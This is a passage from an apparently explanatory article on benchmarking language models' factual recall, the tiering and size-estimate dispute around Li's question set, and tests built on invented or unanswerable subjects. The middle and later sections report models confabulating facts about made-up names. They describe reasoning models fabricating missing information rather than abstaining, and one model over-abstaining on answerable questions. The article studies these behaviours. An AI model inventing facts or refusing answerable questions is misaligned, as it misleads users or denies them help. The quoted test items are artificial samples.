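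The options also raise the guess floor. With free answers and a floor of 2 percent, a model that recalls 25 of 100 facts scores about 27. With ten options it scores about 33, and with four, about 44. If it can rule out two of the four each time, perhaps because they are obviously in the wrong country, it scores about 63. The tester has to invent the wrong options, and weak ones raise the floor well above one in four.

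Recognition can still be worth testing. A model that fails to produce a fact but picks it from good options far more often than chance has probably encoded something about it. The test is more informative if the model can decline to answer and the tester checks whether its choices are stable. Artificial Analysis does both in its Decision Index. One of the index's multiple-choice tests includes an option to decline, and another checks whether a model makes the same decision when the options change order or wording. A model that switches from Dalmally to another village when the order changes probably didn't know the answer.

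### Defects in Li's 1,400 questions

The question set in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has many defects despite careful rules. It contains 557 questions based on Wikidata, 345 about computer science researchers, 401 written by GPT-5 and 97 others.

In the version now published, Li reports that an automatic check flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions. Of these, 59 were about researchers who share a name with someone else, 29 were about Wikidata entries that share a label with another entry, and one had an answer known to be wrong. An outside audit of an earlier version had flagged 131 questions, including 86 of the 345 about researchers.

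Much of the difference probably comes from the audits' citation thresholds. Li flagged a researcher if a namesake at another institution had at least 100 citations, while the outside audit required only 50. Neither audit gives an exact count of bad questions. Each researcher question includes the words "In computer science", so a namesake in chemistry may cause no confusion. A search for shared names also can't find questions like the one about Oxford, where the university is clear but people disagree about what counts as its founding.

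The database that supplied the researchers also mixed up people who shared a name. Sixteen of the people in the hardest level turned out not to be computer scientists. Their profiles belonged to chemists, virologists, radiologists and others with the same names. No model could have answered those questions correctly, however much it had stored, so Li had to replace these people.

### Why the hardest questions have the most defects

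Obscure facts have fewer sources and fewer people correcting them. Questions about researchers, who can share a name, also make up 259 of the 600 questions in Li's three hardest levels. But defective questions would collect in those levels even if they were spread evenly at the start, because Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer is marked wrong, so the question looks very hard.

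Suppose a tester drafts 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. A model answers 80 percent of the sound questions correctly and never matches a wrong key, so it fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. If the tester keeps only these 240 failures as a "hard" set, the share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. With a model that answers 95 percent of the sound questions correctly, about half of the hard set would be faulty.

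The same thing happened in Li's set. When Li corrected the answer keys of five questions in the hardest level, all five dropped two levels, because answers that had been marked wrong were now marked right. One of Li's filters removes questions that a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong, which is often a sign of ambiguity. The filter can't catch a question if every model gives the same answer and the key marks it wrong.

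Any benchmark that removes easy questions, including AA-Omniscience, runs this risk. A question with a wrong answer key never becomes saturated, so it stays in the benchmark through each round of removals while sound questions are dropped. It is therefore important that Artificial Analysis repaired faulty questions in the same update.

### How a wrong key imitates confabulation

Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017, which Li accepted as correct. Under the old key, a model that had learned Wikidata's mistake would have received full credit, while a model that had learned the correct year would have been marked wrong, the same as one that made up a year. A model that replied "I don't know" would have looked more honest than one that answered 2017.

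Wrong answer keys can greatly inflate a hallucination rate. Suppose a benchmark calculates the rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses not marked correct, including abstentions. If 10 of its 100 questions have wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent. Its hallucination rate is 100 percent, because it never abstained and its other 10 answers were all marked wrong.

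In a large set, faulty questions may still have little effect on the average score. When Li removed the 89 flagged questions, the overall results barely changed. But faulty questions are a bigger problem for anyone studying confabulation, because they are concentrated among the confident wrong answers that such a study examines. A simple precaution is to list the questions on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer and check those by hand. Some will reflect common misconceptions, and others errors in the answer key.

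Repairing a question set can introduce new weaknesses. Before Li's audit, all the Wikidata questions in the two hardest levels asked for founding years. Li replaced about half of them with other kinds of question to add variety. One of the new questions asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. A model could guess the answer, Canada, far more easily than a year.

### When test questions leak

Once questions are public, they can end up in training data. If a model trains on "In what year was Hunan Normal University founded?" together with the answer, 1938, it may well store the fact and later answer from memory. But the tester chose this fact to represent thousands of similar ones. If the model learned it because it was on the test, the score is a less reliable measure of how many of the others the model knows.

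Li says in one place that the questions should stay private, but elsewhere that the full set is released. If the questions leak, Li says the same procedure can produce a new set from different people and places in a few hours. But the new set would also need auditing, and the last audit took ten rounds.

Artificial Analysis publishes a small sample of its questions and keeps the rest private. For version 1.1, it compared models' scores on the two sets, subtracting wrong answers from right ones. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports a correlation of r = 0.991 across 86 models, where 1 would mean that the two scores rise and fall together perfectly. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

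The public and private results agree partly because Artificial Analysis adjusted the public sample to make them match, so the agreement is weaker evidence against leakage than it looks. It shows that the sample is a good stand-in for the full test, at least for the models available at launch. It doesn't rule out that some of those models had seen the questions, though the new sample had had little time to enter anyone's training data anyway.

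The figures become more useful later, as a baseline. If a model released next year does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, training on the public sample is a likely reason. The tester should look at that model's own gap, because the summary figures could easily hide it. A 20-point advantage for one model out of 86 would move the average gap by less than a quarter of a point. If every model gained 10 points on the public questions, the correlation would not change.

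Small gaps mean little, since chance alone can produce them. With a public sample of 600 questions, the size of the first one, a model that answered half correctly would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The method also depends on the private questions staying private. To test a model that runs on its maker's servers, the tester has to send the maker every question. If the maker then trained on both sets, both scores would rise and the gap would stay close to zero.

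## Grading questions by how obscure the fact is

A question is useless for comparing two models if both can answer it or neither can, even if it is clear, private and hard to guess. Almost any model can name the capital of Norway, but very few can give the year a little-known museum opened. The average score on a test also depends on how many famous subjects the tester happens to include. If a model correctly answers 90 percent of questions about famous writers and 10 percent of questions about village poets, its average can fall anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, depending on the mix of questions.

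Models do worse on obscure subjects largely because they have seen less text about them, and so have had fewer chances to learn the facts. Their storage capacity is also limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used controlled sets of facts to estimate that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). A small model therefore reaches its limit sooner, and the facts it has seen least often are the most likely to be missing or hard to recall.

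### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this on models whose training text is public. For each quiz question, they identified the main subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?", and counted the training documents that mention both. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

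A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent of the documents contained the answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant. They also considered whether questions about rare facts are harder for reasons other than rarity. People who could see the source text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so the wording probably didn't make those questions harder. That comparison can't show whether answers about famous subjects are easier to guess.

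To test for cause and effect, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every matching document, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally matched many documents, while both models did badly on questions that had matched few. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the text, so the second model also had less training, which may explain a little of the gap. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the correlation because both models answered the same questions.

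Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. Extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵, a thousand times fewer, which suggests how imprecise such a long extrapolation is.

### PopQA and Head-to-Tail

A month later, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure of obscurity in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 types of fact from Wikidata, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known each subject was. They tested ten models, and the best, a version of GPT-3, scored 35 percent. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of fact, and the link was stronger in larger models.

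Model size made little difference on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and GPT-3, which is far larger, scored 19 percent. Mallen and colleagues concluded that scaling mainly helps with popular subjects, but Kandpal and colleagues found that it also helps a lot with rare facts. The two groups may have meant different things by "rare". Kandpal and colleagues took their rare questions from existing quiz sets, and Mallen and colleagues found that one of those sets consists mostly of questions about popular subjects.

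Some of that 15 to 19 percent is probably guesswork. When the question asked which country something was in, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity. A model recalling these facts should have done worse on the obscure ones, so the steady accuracy suggests that it was guessing from cues in the names.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions for *Head-to-Tail* about films, books, academic research and general topics. They ranked the subjects by popularity and divided them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. The "head" held the few most popular subjects, the "torso" the next most popular, and the "tail" the rest. For films, the head contained 767 titles and the tail 7.5 million.

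OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 40.3 percent of head questions correctly, 33.4 percent of torso questions and 19.0 percent of tail questions. It could reply "unsure", and its wrong answers also fell, from 23.3 percent of head questions to 15.9 percent of tail questions. Meta's Llama 2 also became less accurate as subjects became more obscure, but its wrong answers rose from 30.3 percent to 38.6 percent.

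The average score can depend heavily on how the groups are weighted. On the film questions, GPT-4 scored 59.3 percent on the head, 55.0 on the torso and 10.9 on the tail. The average is about 42 percent if each group counts equally, but it would be 11 or 12 percent if every film and person in the database counted equally, because nearly all of them are in the tail.

### What larger models have changed

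Newer models can answer questions about much more obscure subjects, but their accuracy still falls as the subjects become more obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts its questions into seven levels of obscurity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at least 99 percent on the three easiest levels, then 95, 82, 58 and 22 percent on the four harder ones. PopQA's questions are too different for a direct comparison with results from 2022, but a test of only famous subjects would not show this model's drop in accuracy.

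*Beyond Questions* (2026) compares recent models on 600 subjects, grouped into three bands by popularity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 24 percent of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39 percent of those about the most popular. The accuracy of its statements varied little across the bands, from 75 to 79 percent. Popularity made almost no difference for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which produced only 6 to 8 percent of the facts in each band.

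### Measuring how well known a fact is

Page views are free and easy to collect, but they count readers, not mentions in a model's training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two using OLMo, a family of models whose 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text are public. Across 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products, page views had an average correlation of 0.755 with the number of mentions in that text, but the correlation was only 0.10 among the rarest.

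From 5,000 subjects of each type, Mozafari and colleagues kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. The high correlation therefore mostly shows that page views can separate the very obscure from the very famous. The low one is partly a result of comparing subjects that are all about equally rare. Testers are therefore better off using broad bands of page views and not reading much into small differences at the obscure end.

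Researchers also commonly use links to measure obscurity. Some count the Wikipedia language editions that cover a subject, and others count links from other database entries. Li found a correlation of 0.50 between the number of language editions and how often models answered correctly. For 78 questions with page-view data, page views had a correlation of 0.77, and adding language editions did not improve the prediction. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views, links, article length and the number of recorded facts into one score. This may smooth out errors in each measure, but all four describe the subject rather than the particular fact. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own count of links.

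This matters most for obscure facts about famous subjects. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years. Models answered 30 percent of name questions and 26 percent of year questions correctly for little-known subjects, compared with 73 and 47 percent for prominent ones. Thousands of documents may mention a famous bridge by name, but few give the year it opened. Models also did better on questions about the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would predict. They did worse than predicted on the founding years of towns, perhaps because most text about a town concerns its weather, sport or transport.

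Counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer gives a closer measure of how obscure a fact is than counting mentions of either one. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the two appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either one alone no longer predicted accuracy. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that, for questions about films, songs and basketball players, joint mentions in Wikipedia tracked accuracy better than the popularity of either the subject or the answer.

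Joint counts take far more work, and companies rarely publish the training text of their best models. Researchers can use an open collection instead, because Kandpal and colleagues found that questions ranked similarly by joint count in five collections, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But a company may also have trained on books or licensed archives that no open collection contains.

The popularity of the answer also matters, because models often guess well-known names. About 40 to 70 percent of the wrong answers that Ni and colleagues examined in GPT-3.5 were more popular than the right ones. The pattern was strongest for players' birthplaces, where the model kept naming the same large cities, but for films the typical wrong director was less well known than the right one. A tester should therefore check that the answers don't become more or less famous along with the subjects, since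 that would make guessing succeed more often in some bands than in others.

Models can also invent answers about famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on a model's associations with the subject from other errors. For a small Llama model, errors based on these associations accounted for 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent about the most popular, although correct answers also rose, from 5 percent to 52 percent.

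### Li's seven tiers

A tester can also use models to grade how obscure a fact is. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200, using six reference models of increasing size. A question's tier depends on the smallest model that answers it correctly, and the last tier holds the questions that all six get wrong.

| Tier | First reference model to answer | Example | Gain in score per tenfold increase in model size |
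|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway | 7 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 14 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 28 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 30 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | 22 points |
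| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 8 points |
| 7 | None | River that the Bolshaya Khopa flows into | 2 points |

This method tests the fact itself and doesn't need page views. But one model's mistake can move a question to another tier, which may be why a question about the Battle of Hastings is in tier 3. The tiers also can't fairly measure the reference models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 94 percent on tier 6 because Li filled that tier with questions it had answered correctly. The tiers also differ in more than obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in tier 1, and half of those in tier 7 are about computer scientists.

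Li gave the test to 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and averaged each model's seven tier scores. The average, A, rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the model's size:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. The line predicts a score of about 40 percent for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56 percent for one with 100 billion and 72 percent for one with a trillion. Its R² is 0.910, so size accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores.

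The line is straight partly because of the test's design. Li chose reference models of widely varying sizes, so each tier starts to yield correct answers at a different size, and averaging the tiers produces a steady rise. Within a single tier the relation is much less even, as the last column of the table shows. But the fit does not depend only on the reference models. When Li predicted each model's score from a line fitted to the other 92, R² was still 0.907.

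Li also checked whether scores improved over time across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, they rose by about 2 points a month. Newer models of the same size had become much better at reasoning without recalling detectably more obscure facts. Slow progress in recall is still possible, because the margin of error includes gains of up to 0.33 points a month, or about 4 points a year.

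### The dispute over model sizes

The equation can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's size from its score. Li did this for closed models, whose makers do not disclose parameter counts. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online.

Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found that the code did not match the paper. Li had subtracted a point for each wrong answer, which can make a tier's score negative. According to the paper, negative scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining. The line relating score to model size became flatter, so a strong model's lead over small models led to a far larger size estimate.

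When the researchers removed this adjustment and dropped the 131 questions their audit had flagged, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion. They warned against trusting that number too, and saw it as evidence that such estimates are unreliable and sensitive to the choice of method. Their corrected line fitted the open models less well and had a wider margin of error.

Li accepted the criticism in a public reply and conceded that the paper had come out too early. Li had tried 12 combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and said the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper drops the penalty, so no score can be negative, and removes the 89 questions that Li's own check flagged. Its 90 percent range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

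| Model | First version | Outside reanalysis | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 trillion | 4.7 trillion | Left out, as a reference model |

Even the relative sizes are uncertain. GPT-5.5 is only slightly larger than Claude Opus 4.7 in the reanalysis, but more than six times as large in the revision. If wrong answers aren't penalized, declining to answer counts the same as answering wrongly, so a cautious model looks smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 percent overall and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 percent. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 percent of the tier 5 questions, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent. Li treats the size estimates for models that often decline as lower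 bounds.

The results for open models held up much better. The outside researchers also found no detectable gain over time at fixed size, even after allowing for differences between companies and model families. Size and score remained closely related after the revision. The first version's claim that every model scored close to zero on tier 7 did not hold up, because those scores came from a penalty that cancelled right answers against wrong ones. Without the penalty, the median model scores about 8 percent and the best reach 22 to 28 percent, partly through lucky guesses.

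### Building a test that gives a curve

A tester who wants to find the limits of a model's knowledge can divide the questions into bands, or *strata*, by how well known the facts are. Joint mentions are the best measure if the tester can count them. Page views are adequate if the bands are broad, such as when each band covers ten times as many monthly views as the one below. The tester can also use reference models, provided they don't then compare those models with others.

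Each band should contain the same mix of fact types. If the famous band has questions about countries and the obscure band has questions about film directors, the curve will reflect both how obscure the facts are and how easy the answers are to guess. For the same reason, the tester should measure separately in each band how often guessing alone gives the right answer.

Asking more questions makes each point on the curve more precise. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 percent accuracy, that gives about 14 points either way with 50 questions, 7 with 200 and 3.5 with 800. A small pilot can show where accuracy falls fastest, and most of the questions should go there. Li gave every tier 200 questions, but regards this as wasteful because models' scores differ mainly in tiers 3 to 5.

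Suppose a tester asks two models 200 questions in each of five bands:

| Monthly page views of the subject | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 95% | 70% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% | 60% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 15% | 40% |
| Under 100 | 5% | 30% |
| **Average** | **50%** | **50%** |

The averages are equal, but the models would suit different users. If 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent of a user's questions fell into the five bands, from most to least popular, Model A would answer 81 percent correctly and Model B 62 percent. For a local historian whose questions had the opposite mix, Model A would answer 19 percent correctly and Model B 38 percent. A published average should therefore include its weights, and preferably the whole curve with its margins of error.

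Model B's curve may be flatter because the model trained on specialist archives, or because it abstains on questions about famous subjects that it could answer. The tester can check for the latter by reporting abstentions in each band. Model B may also be good at guessing. If it still gets 28 percent right in the bottom band when invented names replace the real ones, guessing accounts for almost all of its 30 percent score there.

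## Making questions the model cannot know the answer to

When a model gives the wrong founding year for an obscure museum, it may have stored the right year and failed to recall it. Asking about something the model cannot have stored rules out that explanation, since any specific answer must come from something other than recall.

Neuropsychologists use such questions to study confabulation in its original sense, the false statements that some people with memory damage make about their lives or the world without meaning to deceive anyone. Gianfranco Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 areas. Healthy people should answer "I don't know" to the questions in two of these areas, one on general knowledge ("What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?") and one on personal memory ("Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?").

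Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2017), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, gave the battery to 13 patients who confabulated severely and 13 healthy people of similar age and education. The healthy group confabulated only occasionally. The patients confabulated most about events in their own past, where a true answer existed. They did not do reliably worse on the "I don't know" questions than on questions about facts such as their age and address. Dalla Barba (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, describes a patient who consistently answered the personal "I don't know" questions, and considers this unusual because even other confabulators mostly reply "I don't know" to them.

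Unanswerable questions alone would therefore have missed much of these patients' confabulation. They could also miss a model that abstains on invented names but makes up details about real people, so they can't replace questions about real facts.

The battery also shows that whether a question's answer is known depends on who is answering. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a patient who said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. Few healthy people could say what he did, but a language model may have stored the answer, since biographies identify him as Charles Stanley Gifford, a co-worker of Monroe's mother.

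### Five kinds of unknown item

| Kind | Example | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can answer it | "Is there intelligent life on other planets?" | Whether the model treats an open question as open | The model may have learned that nobody knows |
| Invented person or thing | The birth year of a novelist the tester made up | Whether the model makes up facts about an unfamiliar name | The name may exist, or may sound made up |
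| Unrecorded or private fact | What Astrid Lindgren ate for breakfast one morning in 1931 | Whether knowing about a subject leads the model to invent details | Nobody can prove that the fact went unrecorded |
| Event after training ended | The winner of a prize awarded last week | Whether the model allows for events since its training | The question expires when newer models appear |
| Missing information | "How many tablets should I give my dog?" | Whether the model notices what the question leaves out | It depends on reading more than on stored facts |

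Questions about invented subjects and unrecorded facts test most directly for confabulation. If a model answers that nobody knows whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, it may be recalling what it has read. A model asked who won a prize last week might name last year's winner, which is recalling an outdated fact, or even predict the new winner correctly. If a question depends on a dog's weight but doesn't give it, a model that assumes a weight has wrongly treated the question as answerable, but this reveals little about what it has stored.

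Questions about unrecorded facts are useful because they can be about famous people, and a model trained on a lot of text about Lindgren may be less likely to abstain than one that has never seen her name. But the more natural the question, the more likely it is that someone wrote down the answer. A biographer may well have named Lindgren's first schoolteacher. A biographer is much less likely to have recorded what she ate for breakfast on a particular day, but a question about that sounds like a trick.

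### From SelfAware to AbstentionBench

Early test sets relied mainly on questions that nobody can answer. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced one such set, SelfAware. The researchers collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable, including philosophical questions and matters of taste. They then added 2,337 answerable questions, chosen because they were close in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

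*Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023) introduced Known-Unknown Questions, a dataset with almost equal numbers of known and unknown questions. One of the unknown questions asks what year the next financial crisis will occur. The labels give the reason each unknown question has no definite answer, so a tester can score each type of unknown separately.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It sorts the questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing background and unclear intent. Models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never abstained on a medical set. A good score on questions with unknown answers is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on the other kinds.

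Their most surprising result was that two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The drop also appeared in math and science, the subjects that the reasoning training had emphasized. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but not in their final answers. In one example, a model made up the information missing from a math problem and then solved it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct final answers teaches models to answer definitively. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states differ between solvable and unsolvable problems even when the models fail to abstain.

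These two reasoning models, both from early 2025, are too few to show that reasoning training always has this effect. Longer reasoning made the answers of one of them, s1.1, more accurate, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

### How PhantomBench invents its subjects

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a program to invent subjects on a much larger scale. It contains 62,411 items, of which 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places.

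To create a made-up term, the program takes a real one, such as "nuclear chemistry", and replaces half of its words. A replacement can come from another real term or be a blend of two words. For example, the program blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" to make "entermolecule chemistry". To create a made-up name, the program joins a common pattern to a rarer word or phrase from the same category. For example, it joined "Battle for" and "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner".

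Jung and Gonen then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents containing over 2.6 trillion tokens. They rejected any that appeared even once in any of four capitalizations. Of 109,573 candidates, 31,001 were already in the collection, and 5,549 of those appeared more than 1,000 times. Without this search, a tester could easily end up asking about real things. Finally, they removed some of the names that followed overused patterns, leaving the 62,411.

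They asked each model whether the thing existed, what it meant, when it began or happened, and where. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of all these questions on which the model did not abstain. Across six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, average rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

The models did much better when asked directly whether something existed than when asked what it meant, with average error rates of 16.2 and 33.4 percent. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, had a wider gap on a sample of about 1,000 terms, with error rates of 6 and 42 percent. Asking what something means implies that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did.

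But part of the gap may come from the questions themselves. "Does this term actually exist?" suggests that the term might not exist, and a model that always replied "no" would get a perfect score. A model can also sometimes work out what an invented term would mean, as with Jung and Gonen's example "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader could reasonably infer that the term means skin inflammation caused by the drug. The language model that graded the answers was told to count such an explanation as a hallucination unless it came with enough caveats.

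Answers about dates are better evidence of confabulation than answers about meanings, because nobody can infer a date from the parts of a made-up term. On the sample of terms, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 26 percent for meanings to 1 percent for dates, so when asked for meanings it may mostly have been explaining the words. Gemma 3's rate fell only from 87 to 69 percent, so it was inventing dates for most of the terms.

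The reasoning models in this study also had high rates on every question except the one about existence. The rate for the dates of terms in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 55 percent at the low thinking setting to 31 percent at the medium one, but the drop may come from which questions the model finished rather than from the extra thinking. The rates include only completed answers, and the model finished nearly all of these questions at the low setting but only 51 percent at the medium one.

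A model can abstain from answering and still make things up. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or made-up information in 11. When asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B replied that there appeared to be no well-known event of that name, but then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

### Whether invented subjects can stand in for rare ones

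Jung and Gonen argue that models treat invented subjects much as they treat rare real ones. This would be very useful if true, because testers can invent as many subjects as they need and don't have to find reliable answers about obscure real ones.

To test the idea, the researchers compared the invented subjects with rare ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which had at least 500. They calculated abstention rates for eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of subjects, or 64 combinations. The rates for invented subjects correlated more strongly with those for rare subjects (0.777) than with those for common ones (0.306). Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare subjects, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user meant something else.

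This is good evidence that a model cautious about invented names will also be cautious about rare real ones. But two rates can be highly correlated without being equal, so a tester can't use one as an estimate of the other.

The right reply can also differ between invented subjects and rare real ones. A model should not give a date for an invented festival, but it may know the date of a rare real one. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on rare subjects, not how often the models' answers were correct, so their results can't show how often models confabulate about these subjects.

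The invented names were also less lifelike because they sounded less specific. Two people rated how specific the names sounded on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the invented ones an average of 2.64 and the rare real ones 3.62. Models were somewhat more likely to hallucinate about terms and names that looked more plausible, so clumsy names may make models look more reliable than better names would.

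Questions about invented subjects are a reasonable way to compare how cautiously models treat unfamiliar names, but a tester who wants to know how often a model is wrong about rare diseases still needs questions about real ones.

### When an invented name turns out to exist

A name can be missing from Dolma and still belong to something real, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and no collection contains everything. Exact searches also miss variants, so a search for "constantflow element" won't find "constant flow element".

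Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 of their items in two more ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, flagged 4.6 percent of them as existing. A search of Dolma found variants of 6.9 percent, though some of the variants meant something different. Removing the items flagged by either check hardly changed the hallucination rates. This suggests that a few real items don't distort comparisons between models, but any single "hallucination" may still be a correct answer about something real.

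People's names are harder to check, because a plausible name probably belongs to someone. But the test only requires that the model could not have stored the particular fact. If an unknown person shares an invented novelist's name, the question still works unless the training text describes that person as a novelist.

The check is most convincing when the model's training text is public. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested the Pythia models, which were trained only on The Pile, a public text collection. They had another model replace real subjects with invented ones of similar background, such as Australian-sounding names for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They then searched The Pile for a sample of the real and invented names. Depending on the type of fact, the median real subject appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the main training text,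 and the median invented one between 0 and 2 times. Some invented names had therefore appeared in training, and removing them would require checking each name.

For a closed model, the tester can only say that several searches found no sign of the subject.

### Know2Guess and the style of unknown questions

Even if every invented subject is truly unknown, a model may be able to recognize the questions by their style. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, measured how easily this could happen in their own benchmark. It has 960 answerable questions from five public collections and 240 unknown ones made from templates:

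- 96 ask about an invented subject, such as who created the mural "Northern Survey" for the Alderport civic hall.
- 84 combine plausible elements into a relation that no source supports, such as who received the Valewick Medal for the radio series "Hollow Protocol".
- 60 leave out necessary information. In one, someone moves one of two identical folders, and the model must say which.

The researchers had several people review each unknown item and searched public indexes for its answer. They also made sure no unknown question contained words such as "fictional" or "imaginary".

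They then trained a simple classifier on 120 of the questions, only 27 of them unknown. It used only short sequences of letters and words and had no information about whether any of the subjects existed. On the other 1,080 questions, its AUROC was 0.98. AUROC is the probability that the classifier will give a randomly chosen unknown question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

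The unknown questions in the test came from different templates than those in the training set, so the classifier had not just memorized their wording. Words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" suggested an unknown question, while "is" and "what" suggested an answerable one. At its standard cutoff, the classifier flagged none of the answerable questions and only 46 percent of the unknown ones, though a lower cutoff would have caught more of the unknown ones.

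A language model could use the same clues. If it has learned that questions about oddly named medals and civic halls tend to be unanswerable, it could abstain on all of them without detecting which subjects it has information about. It would then also abstain on a real but oddly named medal that it has information about, and answer confidently about an invented person with an ordinary name. The classifier's success means that a high score can't rule out this shortcut, though it doesn't prove that any model uses it.

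The three kinds of unknown question also differed in difficulty. Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, abstained on all the test questions with missing information and 98 percent of those about a single invented subject, but only 85 percent of those with an unsupported relation. Unsupported relations can also be hidden inside longer chains of facts.

### A perfect score from too much caution

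In Know2Guess, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B abstained on all 213 unknown questions, but also on 312 of the 867 answerable ones (36 percent). The newer Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92 percent of the unknown questions and only 6 percent of the answerable ones. A test containing only unknown questions would have ranked Qwen3-8B higher.

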